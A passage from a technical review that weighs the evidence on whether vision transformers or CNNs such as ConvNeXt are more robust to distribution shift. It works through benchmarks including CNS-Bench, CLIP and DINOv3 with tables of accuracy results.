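| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiT-R152x2 | 48.4% | 99.9% | 5.0 points | 35.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 48.2% | 99.9% | 3.6 points | 35.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 52.8% | 95.7% | 4.0 points | 47.2% |
| Swin-L | 48.7% | 99.7% | 4.5 points | 30.1% |

All four networks relied almost entirely on the digit, which was enough during training because each half of the image predicted the class perfectly. But the result shows that a network able to combine distant parts of an image may still ignore half of it.

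ConvNeXt-L depends slightly less on backgrounds than either transformer. The difference is much smaller than the spread among the CNNs in the study, whose background gaps range from 2.9 points for ConvNeXt-XL to 7.0 for BiT-R50x1.

The four transformers vary more than the nine CNNs in how often they classify pictures by shape rather than texture, with a range of 20 points compared with less than 7. ViT-L/16 chooses the shape far more often than any other network, but ViT-B/16 does so for only 30.8% of the pictures, about as often as ConvNeXt-B, and Swin-B has the lowest score of any network, at 27.0%. A preference for shape seems to depend on the particular transformer and its training, so it can't be a general explanation for transformers' robustness.

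### ConvNeXt and DeiT III

Swin borrows several features from CNNs, so its similarity to ConvNeXt might not extend to a plain ViT. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compared ConvNeXt-B with a ViT-B/16 trained with the DeiT III recipe. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, had similar size and compute, and reached 85.5% clean accuracy.

Vishniakov and colleagues found that ConvNeXt and the vision transformer performed about equally on average across robustness tests that included ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-C. They nevertheless list better robustness among ConvNeXt's strengths in their conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with that average.

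The networks also made similar kinds of mistakes. ImageNet-X labels ImageNet photographs with 16 factors, such as an unusual pose or an object that hides part of the target. For each factor, Vishniakov and colleagues divided the error rate on the affected photographs by the overall error rate. The average ratio was 1.43 for ConvNeXt-B and 1.45 for the ViT. The networks differed clearly on only two factors, unusual style and a person blocking the object.

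Larger differences appeared in three other tests. PUG-ImageNet contains photorealistic computer renderings of ImageNet objects with controlled changes in pose, size, texture and other factors. Another test uses the same shape-texture conflicts as before. The third enlarges ordinary ImageNet photographs threefold and keeps only the centre. The study includes several sizes of each network, which allows three comparisons at nearly equal clean accuracy:

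| ConvNeXt, DeiT III | Clean | PUG-ImageNet | Shape chosen over texture | Enlarged photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny, Small | 82.9%, 82.7% | 27.0%, 24.7% | 28.1%, 35.0% | 63.2%, 48.2% |
| Base, Base | 85.5%, 85.5% | 32.2%, 29.4% | 33.3%, 39.8% | 68.5%, 54.8% |
| Huge, Large | 87.0%, 86.8% | 35.6%, 34.3% | 41.3%, 51.3% | 71.5%, 60.1% |

Two networks of one family can differ on PUG-ImageNet even when their clean accuracy is nearly equal. The Large and Huge versions of DeiT III score 86.8% and 86.9% on clean images, but 34.3% and 36.9% on PUG-ImageNet. That 2.6-point gap is larger than two of ConvNeXt's three leads on PUG-ImageNet, and the largest lead is only 2.8 points. At the Huge size, DeiT III scores higher there than ConvNeXt.

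The difference in shape preference is a little clearer. DeiT III leads by 6.5 to 10 points, though its Large and Huge versions differ by 5.8 points. But Swin classifies images by shape less often than ConvNeXt in Pinto and colleagues' test, so DeiT III's lead does not extend to transformers as a whole.

At equal accuracy, ConvNeXt beats DeiT III on enlarged photographs by clearly more than models within either family differ from each other. Even the smallest ConvNeXt, at 63.2%, scores higher than the largest DeiT III, at 59.6%. However, enlargement is a synthetic shift, and the training recipe may be the cause of the gap. DeiT III uses gentler cropping than usual during pretraining on ImageNet-21K, so its training images probably contain fewer objects at extreme sizes.

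### Viewpoint, size and occlusion

Photographs differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a network fails on them. For *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022), Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues built a virtual kitchen in which they could change one thing at a time. They placed 92 everyday objects under 27 kinds of lighting, then rotated the objects, shrank them, put something in front of them or moved the camera, producing 272,000 images.

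They compared ConvNeXt with Swin because the two have similar designs, sizes and recipes. ConvNeXt had higher accuracy over the full collection in all five pairs:

| Pair | Pretraining | Clean: ConvNeXt, Swin | Simulated scenes: ConvNeXt, Swin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny | none | 82.1%, 81.2% | 24.7%, 21.1% |
| Small | none | 83.1%, 83.2% | 27.7%, 22.1% |
| Base | none | 83.8%, 83.5% | 23.5%, 22.7% |
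| Base | ImageNet-21K | 85.8%, 85.2% | 34.0%, 31.5% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K | 86.6%, 86.3% | 43.1%, 36.3% |

The Small pair is the clearest comparison, and ConvNeXt leads by 5.6 points despite slightly lower clean accuracy. The consistency across pairs is some evidence of a real difference. But ConvNeXt-B scores 4.2 points lower than ConvNeXt-S with the same training data, although its clean accuracy is higher. That drop is larger than ConvNeXt's lead over Swin in three of the five pairs.

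Part of ConvNeXt's lead may also come from coping better with computer graphics, whatever the viewpoint. Ruiz and colleagues therefore used a second measure, which considers only objects that a network recognizes under easy conditions:

$$C=\frac{\text{objects recognized under both easy and changed conditions}}{\text{objects recognized under easy conditions}}$$

Suppose a network recognizes 80 of 100 objects from a normal angle and 60 of those 80 from directly above. Then C is 0.75. The 20 objects it missed from the normal angle don't affect C. For this measure, an answer was correct if the right class was among the network's first five choices.

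Each network is therefore tested on a different set of objects. A weaker network may fail on the hard objects under easy conditions and so be tested only on the simple ones, which can make it look more stable. This would tend to favour Swin, so the selection is unlikely to explain ConvNeXt's advantage on C.

By this measure, ConvNeXt was more robust on average when the object or camera rotated, and better in all pairs when the camera looked down from high above. It was also much better with small objects in the Small pair and both pretrained pairs. In the other two pairs, the networks were about equal on small objects, though Swin was slightly better on very small ones.

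In every pair, Swin did better when another object hid most of the target, but the two models were nearly equal under lighter occlusion. Ruiz and colleagues also repeated a test by Naseer and colleagues, who had found that hiding half of an image's squares cut ResNet-50's accuracy to almost zero. ConvNeXt kept much of its accuracy with half of the image hidden. Swin was slightly ahead up to that point and much further ahead beyond it. The collapse is therefore a failure of older CNNs rather than of convolution in general, but resistance to severe occlusion remains one of the better-supported advantages of transformers.

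These results cover a small set of object classes in a single simulated room. They suggest which scene changes may affect CNNs and transformers differently, but they don't show how often those changes would matter in real photographs.

### Styles and weather in graded steps

The main recent result in favour of transformers comes from *CNS-Bench*, which tested more than 40 networks on images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, *CNS-Bench* first adjusted the text input so that the generated pictures would resemble ImageNet photographs, then trained 14 small sets of extra weights for Stable Diffusion, one for each shift. Eight of the shifts are styles, such as a painting, a tattoo or a plush toy, and six are weather or air conditions, such as snow, fog and dust.

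The generator's original weights θ and the extra weights combine as

$$\theta^{*}=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{shift}}$$

where s sets the strength of the shift. At s = 0 the generator draws an ordinary picture of, say, a fox. Raising s in steps of 0.5 to 2.5 adds more and more snow. The extra weights act only during the last 75% of the generation steps, after the rough layout has formed, so the fox stays in roughly the same place.

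To measure robustness, the researchers added up how much a network's error E increases from the unshifted pictures, and divided the sum by the same quantity for AlexNet:

$$\text{rCE}=\frac{\sum_s\left(E_s-E_0\right)}{\sum_s\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_s-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_0\right)}$$

*CNS-Bench* averaged this measure over the shifts, and DeiT III-B scored 0.610 while ConvNeXt-B scored 0.686 (lower is better). Both networks were trained only on ImageNet-1K, and their clean accuracies were 83.7% and 83.8%, respectively. The paper concludes from this that the transformer is more robust.

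The result reverses when error is measured relative to AlexNet without subtracting the starting error. ConvNeXt-B then has the lower error, at 0.359 against 0.396 for DeiT III-B. ConvNeXt loses more accuracy because it starts higher, at 93% on the unshifted generated pictures against 91% for DeiT III. Both score 79% at the greatest shift strength, and ConvNeXt is at least as accurate at every strength. ConvNeXt also does better in a supplementary analysis in *CNS-Bench* that corrects for the linear relation between unshifted and shifted accuracy, which is close to measuring effective robustness.

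The difference is also smaller than the variation within each family. rCE ranges from 0.609 to 0.809 across ConvNeXt's four sizes and from 0.574 to 0.758 across DeiT III's five. ConvNeXt-S has nearly the same rCE as DeiT III-B, even though it is smaller and slightly less accurate on clean images. VMamba, which belongs to neither family, had the best result in the main architecture comparison (0.574).

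The graded steps reveal differences that an average hides. The researchers recorded the strength at which each network first misclassified a picture. As a painting style grew stronger, DeiT III's failures accumulated gradually, whereas ConvNeXt's rose sharply at a strength of 1.5. The better choice of network might therefore depend on how severe the expected changes are.

The styles of generated pictures can resemble natural shifts, although the pictures are not strictly natural because nobody photographed or drew them. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on a mixture of generated and ImageNet pictures raised its accuracy on the real renditions in ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its clean accuracy fell by 2 points. The researchers filtered out pictures that no longer showed the intended object, and people who checked 300 of the remaining pictures found only three without it.

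The match is weaker for weather. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a dataset of real photographs in ten object categories. It scored 68% on real photographs of bad weather. On generated weather, it stayed around 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and never fell as low as 68%. They suggest that the real photographs also differ in size, noise and quality. Changing only the weather makes a failure easier to explain, but it leaves out the combination of changes that makes natural shifts difficult.

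The filter could also bias the comparison between CNNs and transformers. It uses features from DINOv2, a vision transformer, to check whether an object is still recognizable, so it might keep more of the images that are easy for transformers. The researchers excluded ImageNet-trained networks from the filter to reduce bias, but the filter could still favor one architecture.

### Averages over many networks

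*Beyond Accuracy* covers a much larger collection of 326 networks and finds transformers more robust. To compare the two families, it selects 46 CNNs and 46 transformers with closely matched parameter counts. Both groups average 81% clean accuracy. The transformers keep 62% of that accuracy under shift and the CNNs keep 54%, which is a statistically significant difference of roughly 6 percentage points in accuracy under shift.

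The robustness score combines five test sets. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are natural, but the other three are stylized pictures, edge outlines and silhouettes made from existing images. The combined score does not show how much of the 6-point lead would remain on the natural sets alone. Transformers had done especially well on Stylized-ImageNet in several earlier comparisons.

The researchers urge caution because they had less control over this comparison than over their others. They drew equal numbers of CNNs and transformers from different training setups, but the individual recipes could still differ. The significance test doesn't account for such differences, and it treats networks as independent although many share an architecture and a developer.

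Two other comparisons in the same study suggest that training matters. Among networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone, 14 CNNs kept 60% of their clean accuracy and 16 transformers kept 61%. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, the CNNs still kept 60% but the transformers kept 69%, and both groups averaged 84% clean accuracy. The groups are not matched in size, and at least one of the pretrained transformers, EVA02-B/14, had also learned from images without labels (self-supervised learning). Still, the result raises the possibility that transformers gain more robustness from extra data, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found for ViT. The evidence from Swin and ConvNeXt is mixed. In Pinto and colleagues' results, ImageNet-21K pretraining helped Swin-B about 2 points more than ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but it helped ConvNeXt-B more on ImageNet-A. ConvNeXt-B also gained more on Ruiz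 and colleagues' simulated scenes.

Self-supervised pretraining made a larger difference than the choice between CNNs and transformers. Across 25 networks, using it before fine-tuning on ImageNet raised the share of accuracy kept under distribution shift from 58% to 73%. Clean accuracy also rose by 3 points, and the pretraining sets were often larger, so the learning method may not explain the whole gain.

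Two transformers can also differ by more than the transformer and CNN averages do. Hiera-B and a ViT-B/16 pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images both used self-supervised learning on ImageNet-1K, and their clean accuracies are 85% and 84%. Under shift, Hiera-B keeps 76% of its accuracy, but the ViT keeps only 58%. This 18-point gap is more than twice the 8-point gap between the family averages. The families are close among the strongest networks, where the CNN ConvNeXtV2-B keeps 82% and the transformers SwinV2-B and EVA02-B/14 keep 81% and 86%.

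### Comparisons from 2026

ConvNeXt matches or beats Swin on most of the natural test sets. This does not fit Mondal and Jagtap's statement in their review that ViTs "consistently outperform CNNs" outside the training distribution.

When models are not matched on accuracy, a lead under distribution shift may not mean greater robustness. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) trained small driving policies and tested them in unfamiliar conditions. Given the same image features, a ViT policy succeeded in 57.2% of cases and a CNN policy of the same size in 40.4%, though the ViT took about 2.4 times as long to run. The 16.8-point lead is large enough to matter when choosing between these two policies, but it is a difference in raw success and may reflect better driving in general.

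Changes within one family can have effects of the same size. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compared an ordinary ConvNeXt with a modified version whose internal features rotate with the image when it is turned by 90 degrees. The modified network scored 15.3 points higher when trained on one collection of pet photographs and tested on dogs from another. It led by 2.3 points on tissue samples from new hospitals, but the ordinary ConvNeXt led by 4.5 on ImageNetV2. These are also raw differences, but the better network depended on the shift even though both were CNNs.

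## Does architecture matter when models learn from web-scale data?

Most of the networks compared so far were trained on 14 million images or fewer. Newer image models often train on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, and that much data could change which family is more robust. In RobustART, even pretraining on ImageNet-21K moved ViT-B/16 from behind to ahead on ImageNet-C. A fair test needs CNNs and transformers trained on the same large dataset, and few such pairs exist.

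### OpenAI's CLIP models

CLIP learns from pictures with captions instead of class labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced the method and used it to train both ResNets and ViTs on 400 million pairs from the web. One network turns each image into a vector x, and another turns each caption into a vector y, both of length 1. Training pushes matching vectors together and others apart. For a batch of N pairs, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ViTamin*, write the quantity to minimize as

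$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{x_i^{\top}y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{x_i^{\top}y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{y_i^{\top}x_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{y_i^{\top}x_j/\tau}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to an image's own caption among all captions in the batch, and the second is the probability that it gives to a caption's own image among all images in the batch. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in score affect these probabilities. If an image scores 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the only other caption, τ = 0.05 gives the right caption a probability of about 88%. CLIP can classify an image without fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot classification. It turns a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfinch", into a vector and picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's.

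In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested six of OpenAI's networks on seven natural shifts. These are the zero-shot results for five of the networks on five of the shifts, in order of clean accuracy. ResNet50x4 and ResNet50x16 are enlarged versions of ResNet-50.

| CLIP network | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
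| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet101 | 62.3% | 56.1% | 68.0% | 41.1% | 44.2% | 29.4% |
| **ViT-B/32** | 63.4% | 55.7% | 69.3% | 42.4% | 43.6% | 31.4% |
| ResNet50x4 | 66.3% | 59.3% | 72.6% | 44.8% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| **ViT-B/16** | 66.9% | 62.5% | 77.8% | 48.5% | 53.5% | 49.4% |
| ResNet50x16 | 70.7% | 64.1% | 79.2% | 50.7% | 58.9% | 56.4% |

ViT-B/32 and ResNet101 differ by less than 2 points on each of the five shifts, but ViT-B/32's clean accuracy is 1.1 points higher. Linear interpolation between the scores of ResNet101 and ResNet50x4 gives a rough estimate of how a CLIP ResNet with ViT-B/32's clean accuracy would score. ViT-B/32 matches that estimate on ImageNet-R, is slightly above it on ImageNet-Sketch and is 1 to 2 points below it on the other three shifts.

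ViT-B/16 looks much more robust than ResNet50x4, leading it by 3 to 8 points on the shifted datasets at nearly the same clean accuracy. But most of this apparent advantage depends on the table's clean score for ViT-B/16, 66.9%, which is probably too low, since Radford and colleagues report 68.6%. At 66.9%, ViT-B/16 is 2.1 to 5.6 points above the line between the two enlarged ResNets on all five shifts. At 68.6%, it is 1.7 points above the line on ImageNet-R, 0.6 above on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, level with it on ImageNet-A, and 1.2 below on ObjectNet.

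The two remaining shifts, ImageNet-Vid and Youtube-BB, consist of video frames. On ImageNet-Vid, both ViTs are above the ResNets' line, ViT-B/32 by 2.4 points and ViT-B/16 by 4.6 despite its higher clean score. On Youtube-BB, ViT-B/32 is level with the line and ViT-B/16 is 2.7 points above it. This is the most consistent sign of a transformer advantage in the CLIP results, though it comes from only two transformers.

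The enlarged ResNets also take larger images, 288×288 pixels for ResNet50x4 and 384×384 for ResNet50x16, while both ViTs take 224×224. That probably helps the CNNs on ImageNet-A, where resolution has mattered most. The transformers have a clearer advantage in compute efficiency. Radford and colleagues found CLIP's ViTs about three times as compute-efficient as its ResNets when they used the networks' features for other classification tasks. For a fixed compute budget, a ViT would therefore be more accurate, including under shift, even if neither family is more robust at equal accuracy.

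### The effect of the data

CLIP became well known for its robustness through a comparison that changes both architecture and data. Radford and colleagues compared their best network, a ViT-L/14 that takes 336×336 images, with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both have 76.2% clean accuracy, but the ViT scores 88.9% on ImageNet-R and the ResNet-101 scores 37.7%. The CLIP ResNets show that a CNN can get most of that gain too. CLIP's ResNet50x16 scores 79.2% on ImageNet-R, even though its clean accuracy is more than 5 points below the ResNet-101's.

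Wang and colleagues also tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers with the same architectures, so their results allow a direct comparison of the two effects. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| What changes | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet101, from ImageNet training to CLIP | −13.9 | −8.2 | +30.3 | +15.9 | +11.6 |
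| ViT-B/32, from ImageNet training to CLIP | −15.3 | −15.4 | +24.6 | +9.9 | −0.2 |
| CLIP, from ResNet101 to ViT-B/32 | +1.1 | −0.4 | +1.3 | +1.3 | −0.6 |

Changing the training moves accuracy on renditions and sketches by 10 to 30 points, compared with about 1 point for changing the architecture. The effect of training is even larger than these raw gains suggest, because clean accuracy falls by about 14 points at the same time. ViT-B/32 gains less than ResNet101, perhaps because its "ImageNet" version had already been trained on more data. That version scored 33.6% on ImageNet-A, far above the ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K alone in the 2021 studies.

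However, CLIP differs from ordinary training in its captions, its training objective and its lack of ImageNet labels, as well as in its images. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Alex Fang and colleagues tried to separate five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the distribution those images come from, captions during training, phrases such as "a photo of a" at test time, and the contrastive objective, which trains the model to match images with their captions.

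To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one ResNet-50 on these images with the captions and another with the class labels. Both models followed roughly the same trend between clean and shifted accuracy, and neither came close to OpenAI's models, so captions alone added no effective robustness.

A second experiment used the web images but almost none of the language. Fang and colleagues took a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the images, but not the captions, of YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned photographs. They fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained with all the captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

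Other possible causes explained little of CLIP's robustness. Networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive methods gained little or no effective robustness. Varying the test phrases in more than a hundred ways had no more effect than mixing a model's answers with random guesses. Miller and colleagues had found that the number of images alone does not change effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the distribution of its training images. This fits the finding by Taori and colleagues that more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts.

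Fang and colleagues did not include architecture among the five causes. They relied on Radford and colleagues for the claim that it makes no difference, and they used a ResNet in one experiment and a ViT in the other. Their conclusion that data matters is well supported, but the evidence about architecture comes from comparisons such as ViT-B/32 against ResNet101. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives some further support. For each type of image network it tested, the web-trained zero-shot version was the most robust, fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced that advantage, and versions trained only on ImageNet were not robust. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) agrees that researchers must control for the pretraining data, but treats the exact cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

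Some of the gain might also come from test pictures that were in CLIP's training data. Wang and colleagues attribute part of CLIP's robustness to such overlap. But Radford and colleagues found no overlap with ObjectNet, and removing the duplicates they detected in other test sets rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Either way, the ResNets and ViTs were trained on the same pictures, so overlap is unlikely to favour one family.

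Fine-tuning is a bigger problem for comparisons. When Radford and colleagues fitted a new final classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by 4.7 points and average accuracy under shift fell slightly. A zero-shot CNN could therefore appear more robust than a fine-tuned transformer, or a zero-shot transformer more robust than a fine-tuned CNN, for reasons unrelated to architecture.

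### CLIP in six application domains

More recently, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested OpenAI's CLIP networks on pictures from driving, food photography, manufacturing, medicine, facial expressions and satellite imaging. They report that the ViTs substantially outperform the ResNets in both clean accuracy and robustness.

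The shifts in this study are synthetic. Koddenbrock and colleagues described each domain to the language model GPT-4o, which picked suitable corruptions from a fixed list, such as clouds for satellite pictures. Software then applied them to the test images. The main robustness score, mCE, uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 as the baseline instead of AlexNet and doesn't adjust for clean accuracy. An appendix also gives rCE, which counts only the errors that corruption adds, as in *CNS-Bench*.

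The table compares ResNet101 with ViT-B/32, the pair with similar accuracy on ImageNet. Lower is better for both error measures.

| Domain | Clean: ResNet101, ViT-B/32 | mCE: ResNet101, ViT-B/32 | rCE: ResNet101, ViT-B/32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 66%, 82% | 1.27, 0.84 | 3.74, 6.59 |
| Food | 72%, 71% | 1.48, 1.51 | 1.19, 1.25 |
| Manufacturing | 77%, 61% | 0.83, 1.10 | 1.59, 2.05 |
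| Medicine | 63%, 81% | 1.61, 1.32 | 0.62, 3.15 |
| Facial expressions | 62%, 70% | 1.35, 1.11 | 6.88, 5.14 |
| Satellite | 75%, 75% | 1.49, 1.40 | 2.14, 1.39 |

In all five domains where clean accuracy differs, the network with the higher clean accuracy also has the lower mCE. We would expect this if neither architecture were more robust. ResNet101 does better on rCE in four of the six domains.

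The rCE is not a reliable measure here either. It can make a network look robust when it has little accuracy to lose, and values such as 6.88 can arise because the baseline lost almost nothing. The satellite images give the cleanest comparison, since both networks start at 75% accuracy, and there ViT-B/32 does better on both measures. ViT-B/16 and ResNet50 also start level in manufacturing, at 65%, and the transformer again has the lower mCE (0.98 against 1.05). These two cases suggest a small transformer advantage on corrupted images, in line with many of the ImageNet-C results, but they don't test natural shift.

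### ConvNeXt and ViT in OpenCLIP

OpenAI's CNNs are all ResNets, so a modern CNN may do better with web data than they do. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, includes some ConvNeXts. Vishniakov and colleagues compared a ConvNeXt-B with a ViT-B/16, both trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. The two models are similar in size and computation, and zero-shot clean accuracy is 66.3% for the ConvNeXt and 67.0% for the ViT.

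The CLIP-trained ConvNeXt and ViT did about equally well on average across the robustness tests, as the supervised pair had. On ImageNet-X, the ViT made relatively fewer errors on unusual styles and on pictures with several objects, while ConvNeXt did better on dark ones. ConvNeXt was also better on almost every factor in PUG-ImageNet, which uses computer-rendered pictures. CLIP training nearly removed the difference in how often the two networks classified images by shape rather than texture.

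Vishniakov and colleagues chose these smaller models because most of OpenCLIP's ConvNeXts have no ViT that matches them in accuracy, data and size. For example, ConvNeXt-Large and ViT-L/14 were both trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion image-text pairs, but the ConvNeXt processed 26 billion samples during training and the ViT processed 34 billion. Hugging Face's *Model Card for CLIP-convnext_large_d.laion2B-s26B-b102K-augreg* gives these figures and lists zero-shot clean accuracies of 75.9% to 76.9% for three versions of ConvNeXt-Large, depending on resolution and further training.

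Research on shifts at this scale has concentrated on transformers. *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* reports these scores for two ViTs trained on LAION-2B, which appear here with OpenAI's best ViT:

| Network and data | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-G/14, LAION-2B | 80.1% | 73.6% | 92.1% | 68.9% | 73.0% | 69.3% |
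| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 78.0% | 70.8% | 89.3% | 66.6% | 69.7% | 59.2% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 76.2% | 70.1% | 88.9% | 60.2% | 72.3% | 77.2% |

ViT-H/14 beats OpenAI's network by 6.4 points on sketches but trails it by 18 points on ImageNet-A, even though ViT-H/14 has higher clean accuracy. OpenAI's network takes 336×336 images and the other two take 224×224, which probably accounts for part of the gap on ImageNet-A. Still, two transformers trained on different web datasets can differ more than a ConvNeXt and a ViT trained on the same one.

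The choice of web data also affects how much more training compute helps. Cherti (2023), in *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning*, related average error on five shifted ImageNet test sets to training compute C. For ViTs trained on LAION data, error fell roughly as C^−0.13, so ten times the compute removed about 26% of the errors. For OpenAI's ViTs, error fell roughly as C^−0.24, so ten times the compute removed about 42%. The analysis included only ViTs, so it can't show whether CNNs improve at the same rate.

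Chen and colleagues trained both families on the same web data, DataComp-1B, which has about 1.28 billion captioned images. After one pass through the data, ViT-B/16 reached 65.6% zero-shot clean accuracy, and ConvNeXt-B was about 0.3 points lower by their figures. Moving from the Base to the Large size added 6.3 points for ViT and 4.9 for ConvNeXt. Patch size again mattered, as ConvNeXt beat ViTs with 32-pixel patches but trailed those with 16-pixel patches. Chen and colleagues concluded that a pure CNN has limited capacity when data is abundant, but that claim is about accuracy, and the difference at the Base size is tiny.

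In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion with even more data. They pretrained NFNets, a family of CNNs without batch normalization, on JFT-4B, Google's collection of about 4 billion labelled images, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. Their best network scored 90.4%. Two ViTs pretrained on the slightly smaller JFT-3B had scored 90.2% and 90.45%, and Smith and colleagues estimate that these needed about 1.1 and 2.5 times as much pretraining computation as the NFNet.

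The study reports only loss on held-out JFT images and clean accuracy on ImageNet, so it doesn't measure robustness to distribution shift. Models with equal clean accuracy are likely to have similar accuracy under shift, at least on ImageNetV2, but may differ on other test sets, as the gap between ViT-L/32 and ResNet-50x3 on ImageNet-A showed.

### DINOv3's two families of students

The best comparison of modern networks at this scale comes from Siméoni and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*. They trained a ViT with 6.7 billion parameters without labels or captions, then used it to teach smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts. The training set was 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (September 2026), an ultrasound benchmark that tests two of the smaller ViTs and two of the ConvNeXts.

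These are the scores for 512×512 images. Clean accuracy here refers to ImageNet-ReaL, which uses the ImageNet validation pictures with corrected labels.

| Student | Parameters | GFLOPs | Clean | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 81 | 89.2% | 78.2% | 61.3% |
| **ViT-B** | 86 million | 216 | 89.3% | 76.7% | 64.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 152 | 89.4% | 82.4% | 65.2% |
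| **ViT-L** | 300 million | 721 | 90.2% | 88.1% | 74.8% |

ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B have almost the same size and clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-B leads by 1.5 points on renditions and ViT-B by 2.8 on ObjectNet, so neither is more robust overall. ViT-B needs more than twice as much computation as ConvNeXt-B. ConvNeXt-L has more parameters than ViT-B but needs less computation, and it scores higher on both shifts at nearly equal clean accuracy.

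Clean accuracy is a weak basis for matching these networks because it has almost stopped rising. From ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L it increases by only 0.2 points, while accuracy on each shift increases by about 4 points. Two networks can therefore have similar clean accuracy even when one is considerably better at recognizing objects in general. This may explain ConvNeXt-L's lead over ViT-B.

The results for the smaller students are inconclusive because *DINOv3* lists identical ImageNet-R and ObjectNet scores for ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-S at both tested resolutions, which is probably a copying error. If the scores belong to ConvNeXt-S, it is within about a point of the ViTs' trend on both shifts. If they belong to ConvNeXt-T, it is 5 to 8 points above the trend.

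*DINOv3* also includes ConvNeXts trained on ImageNet-21K's labels, so the effect of training can be compared with the effect of architecture. At 256×256 pixels, the resolution that suits those networks better, the supervised ConvNeXt-B scores 57.3% on ImageNet-R and the DINOv3 version scores 77.2%, despite slightly lower clean accuracy. That 20-point gain is far larger than the 1.5-point difference between ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B. On ObjectNet, however, the gain is only 2.6 points, about the same as the difference between the two architectures. The gains also reflect the large teacher and the training method, so they can't be attributed to the training images alone.

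Bai and colleagues had found that a CNN gains little robustness from a transformer teacher. They trained the student only on ImageNet images, with a teacher of the same size, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Too few modern CNNs have been trained on web-scale data to tell whether the two families differ by a few points. LAION-400M and DINOv3 each provide one closely matched pair of Base-sized networks, and neither pair has a clear overall winner. The largest networks have no comparable pair. DINOv3's ViT students go up to 840 million parameters, but its ConvNeXts stop at 198 million. The largest ViT student scores 90.0% on ImageNet-R and 78.6% on ObjectNet. Transformers have the best scores partly because nobody trained a ConvNeXt of that size with the same teacher.

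## Does the answer hold outside ImageNet?

Renditions, sketches and odd viewpoints are unlike most of the changes that image classifiers meet in use, such as a new hospital, a new camera site or satellite images from a later year. WILDS, a collection of datasets for shifts of this kind, includes three that researchers have used to test both CNNs and transformers:

- **Camelyon17** has small images of tissue, which a network must classify as tumour or normal. The shifted test images come from hospitals that supplied no training images.
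- **iWildCam** has photographs of 182 animal species from automatic cameras in the wild. The shifted test images come from cameras that took none of the training photographs.
- **FMoW** has satellite images in 62 geographical categories. The shifted test images come from later years than the training images.

Researchers usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet or web images and fine-tune it on these datasets, so the results depend on both the pretraining and the fine-tuning recipes.

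### Satellite images and tissue samples

In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16, a ConvNeXt-B and two BiT ResNets, all pretrained on ImageNet-21K. They used SGD with momentum (each step carries over part of the previous ones), AdamW, and two versions of SGD that froze the earliest layers at their pretrained values. For each combination, they tried six learning rates and kept the one with the best clean validation accuracy.

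On FMoW, the clean test images come from around the world between 2002 and 2012, and the shifted ones from Africa in 2017. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under shift:

| Network | SGD | AdamW | SGD, early layers frozen | Frozen, no momentum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
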